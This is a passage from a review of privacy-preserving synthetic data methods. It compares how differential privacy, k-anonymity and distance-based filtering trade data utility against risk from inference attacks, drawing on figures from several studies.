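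Every method loses more utility as the number of attributes grows. Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues (2024), in *Anonymization*, explain that the possible combinations of values soon far outnumber the people, so almost every record is unique. In the insurance data, protecting all 39 attributes instead of 16 raised the number of deleted patients from 394 to 628 and removed ten health conditions from the file altogether. Adding noise to individual records has the same problem, as in the census experiment. Generators that add noise to counts are affected less if they count only a few attributes at a time, but they have limits too. Ganev and colleagues could not use PrivBayes on the handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each.

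Releasing more records adds to the total ε of seed-based generators but not to that of models trained with DP. With the smoothed histogram, it lowers accuracy instead, because releasing m synthetic rows requires adding 2m/ε to every count. In the heart disease test, with two groups and 24 bins, releasing 500 rows at ε = 1 adds the equivalent of 48,000 uniformly spread people to 20,000 real ones. At ε = 5 it adds 9,600, so the real difference becomes visible.

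The effect of k is less clear. Raising it from 5 to 20 in the Texas data lowered both accuracy and the attack's advantage, as expected. On the Adult file and a credit card file, however, k = 5 appeared safer than k = 10. Sarmin and colleagues suggest that a higher k leaves fewer rows, so a classifier memorises more about each one. Their attack measured the risk of publishing the classifier, so this result doesn't mean that a higher k makes the k-anonymised file itself less safe. *Quantifying the Impact of Anonymization-Induced Clinical Data Quality Loss* (2026) compares k = 5, 10 and 15 on a much larger file of 719,387 hospital stays, but it also uses ordinary k-anonymity.

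None of these studies varies k inside a neural generator, where the sources of a synthetic record can't be counted. Plasencia Palacios came closest, but varied k only when anonymising the training data. A data holder would want to see the same neural generator tested on the same data at several values of a proved k, but no such comparison seems to exist.

Some researchers vary the distance to real records instead. In *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data*, Yavo, Khoury and colleagues (2026) took the output of two neural generators and replaced synthetic rows that were too close to a real person, judged against the distance between that person and their nearest real neighbours. They stopped when the share of such rows fell below a chosen threshold. At thresholds of about 20% to 35%, prediction accuracy stayed within about 1% of its original level. But up to a third of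 the rows could still be too close, and attribute inference attacks succeeded about as often as before.
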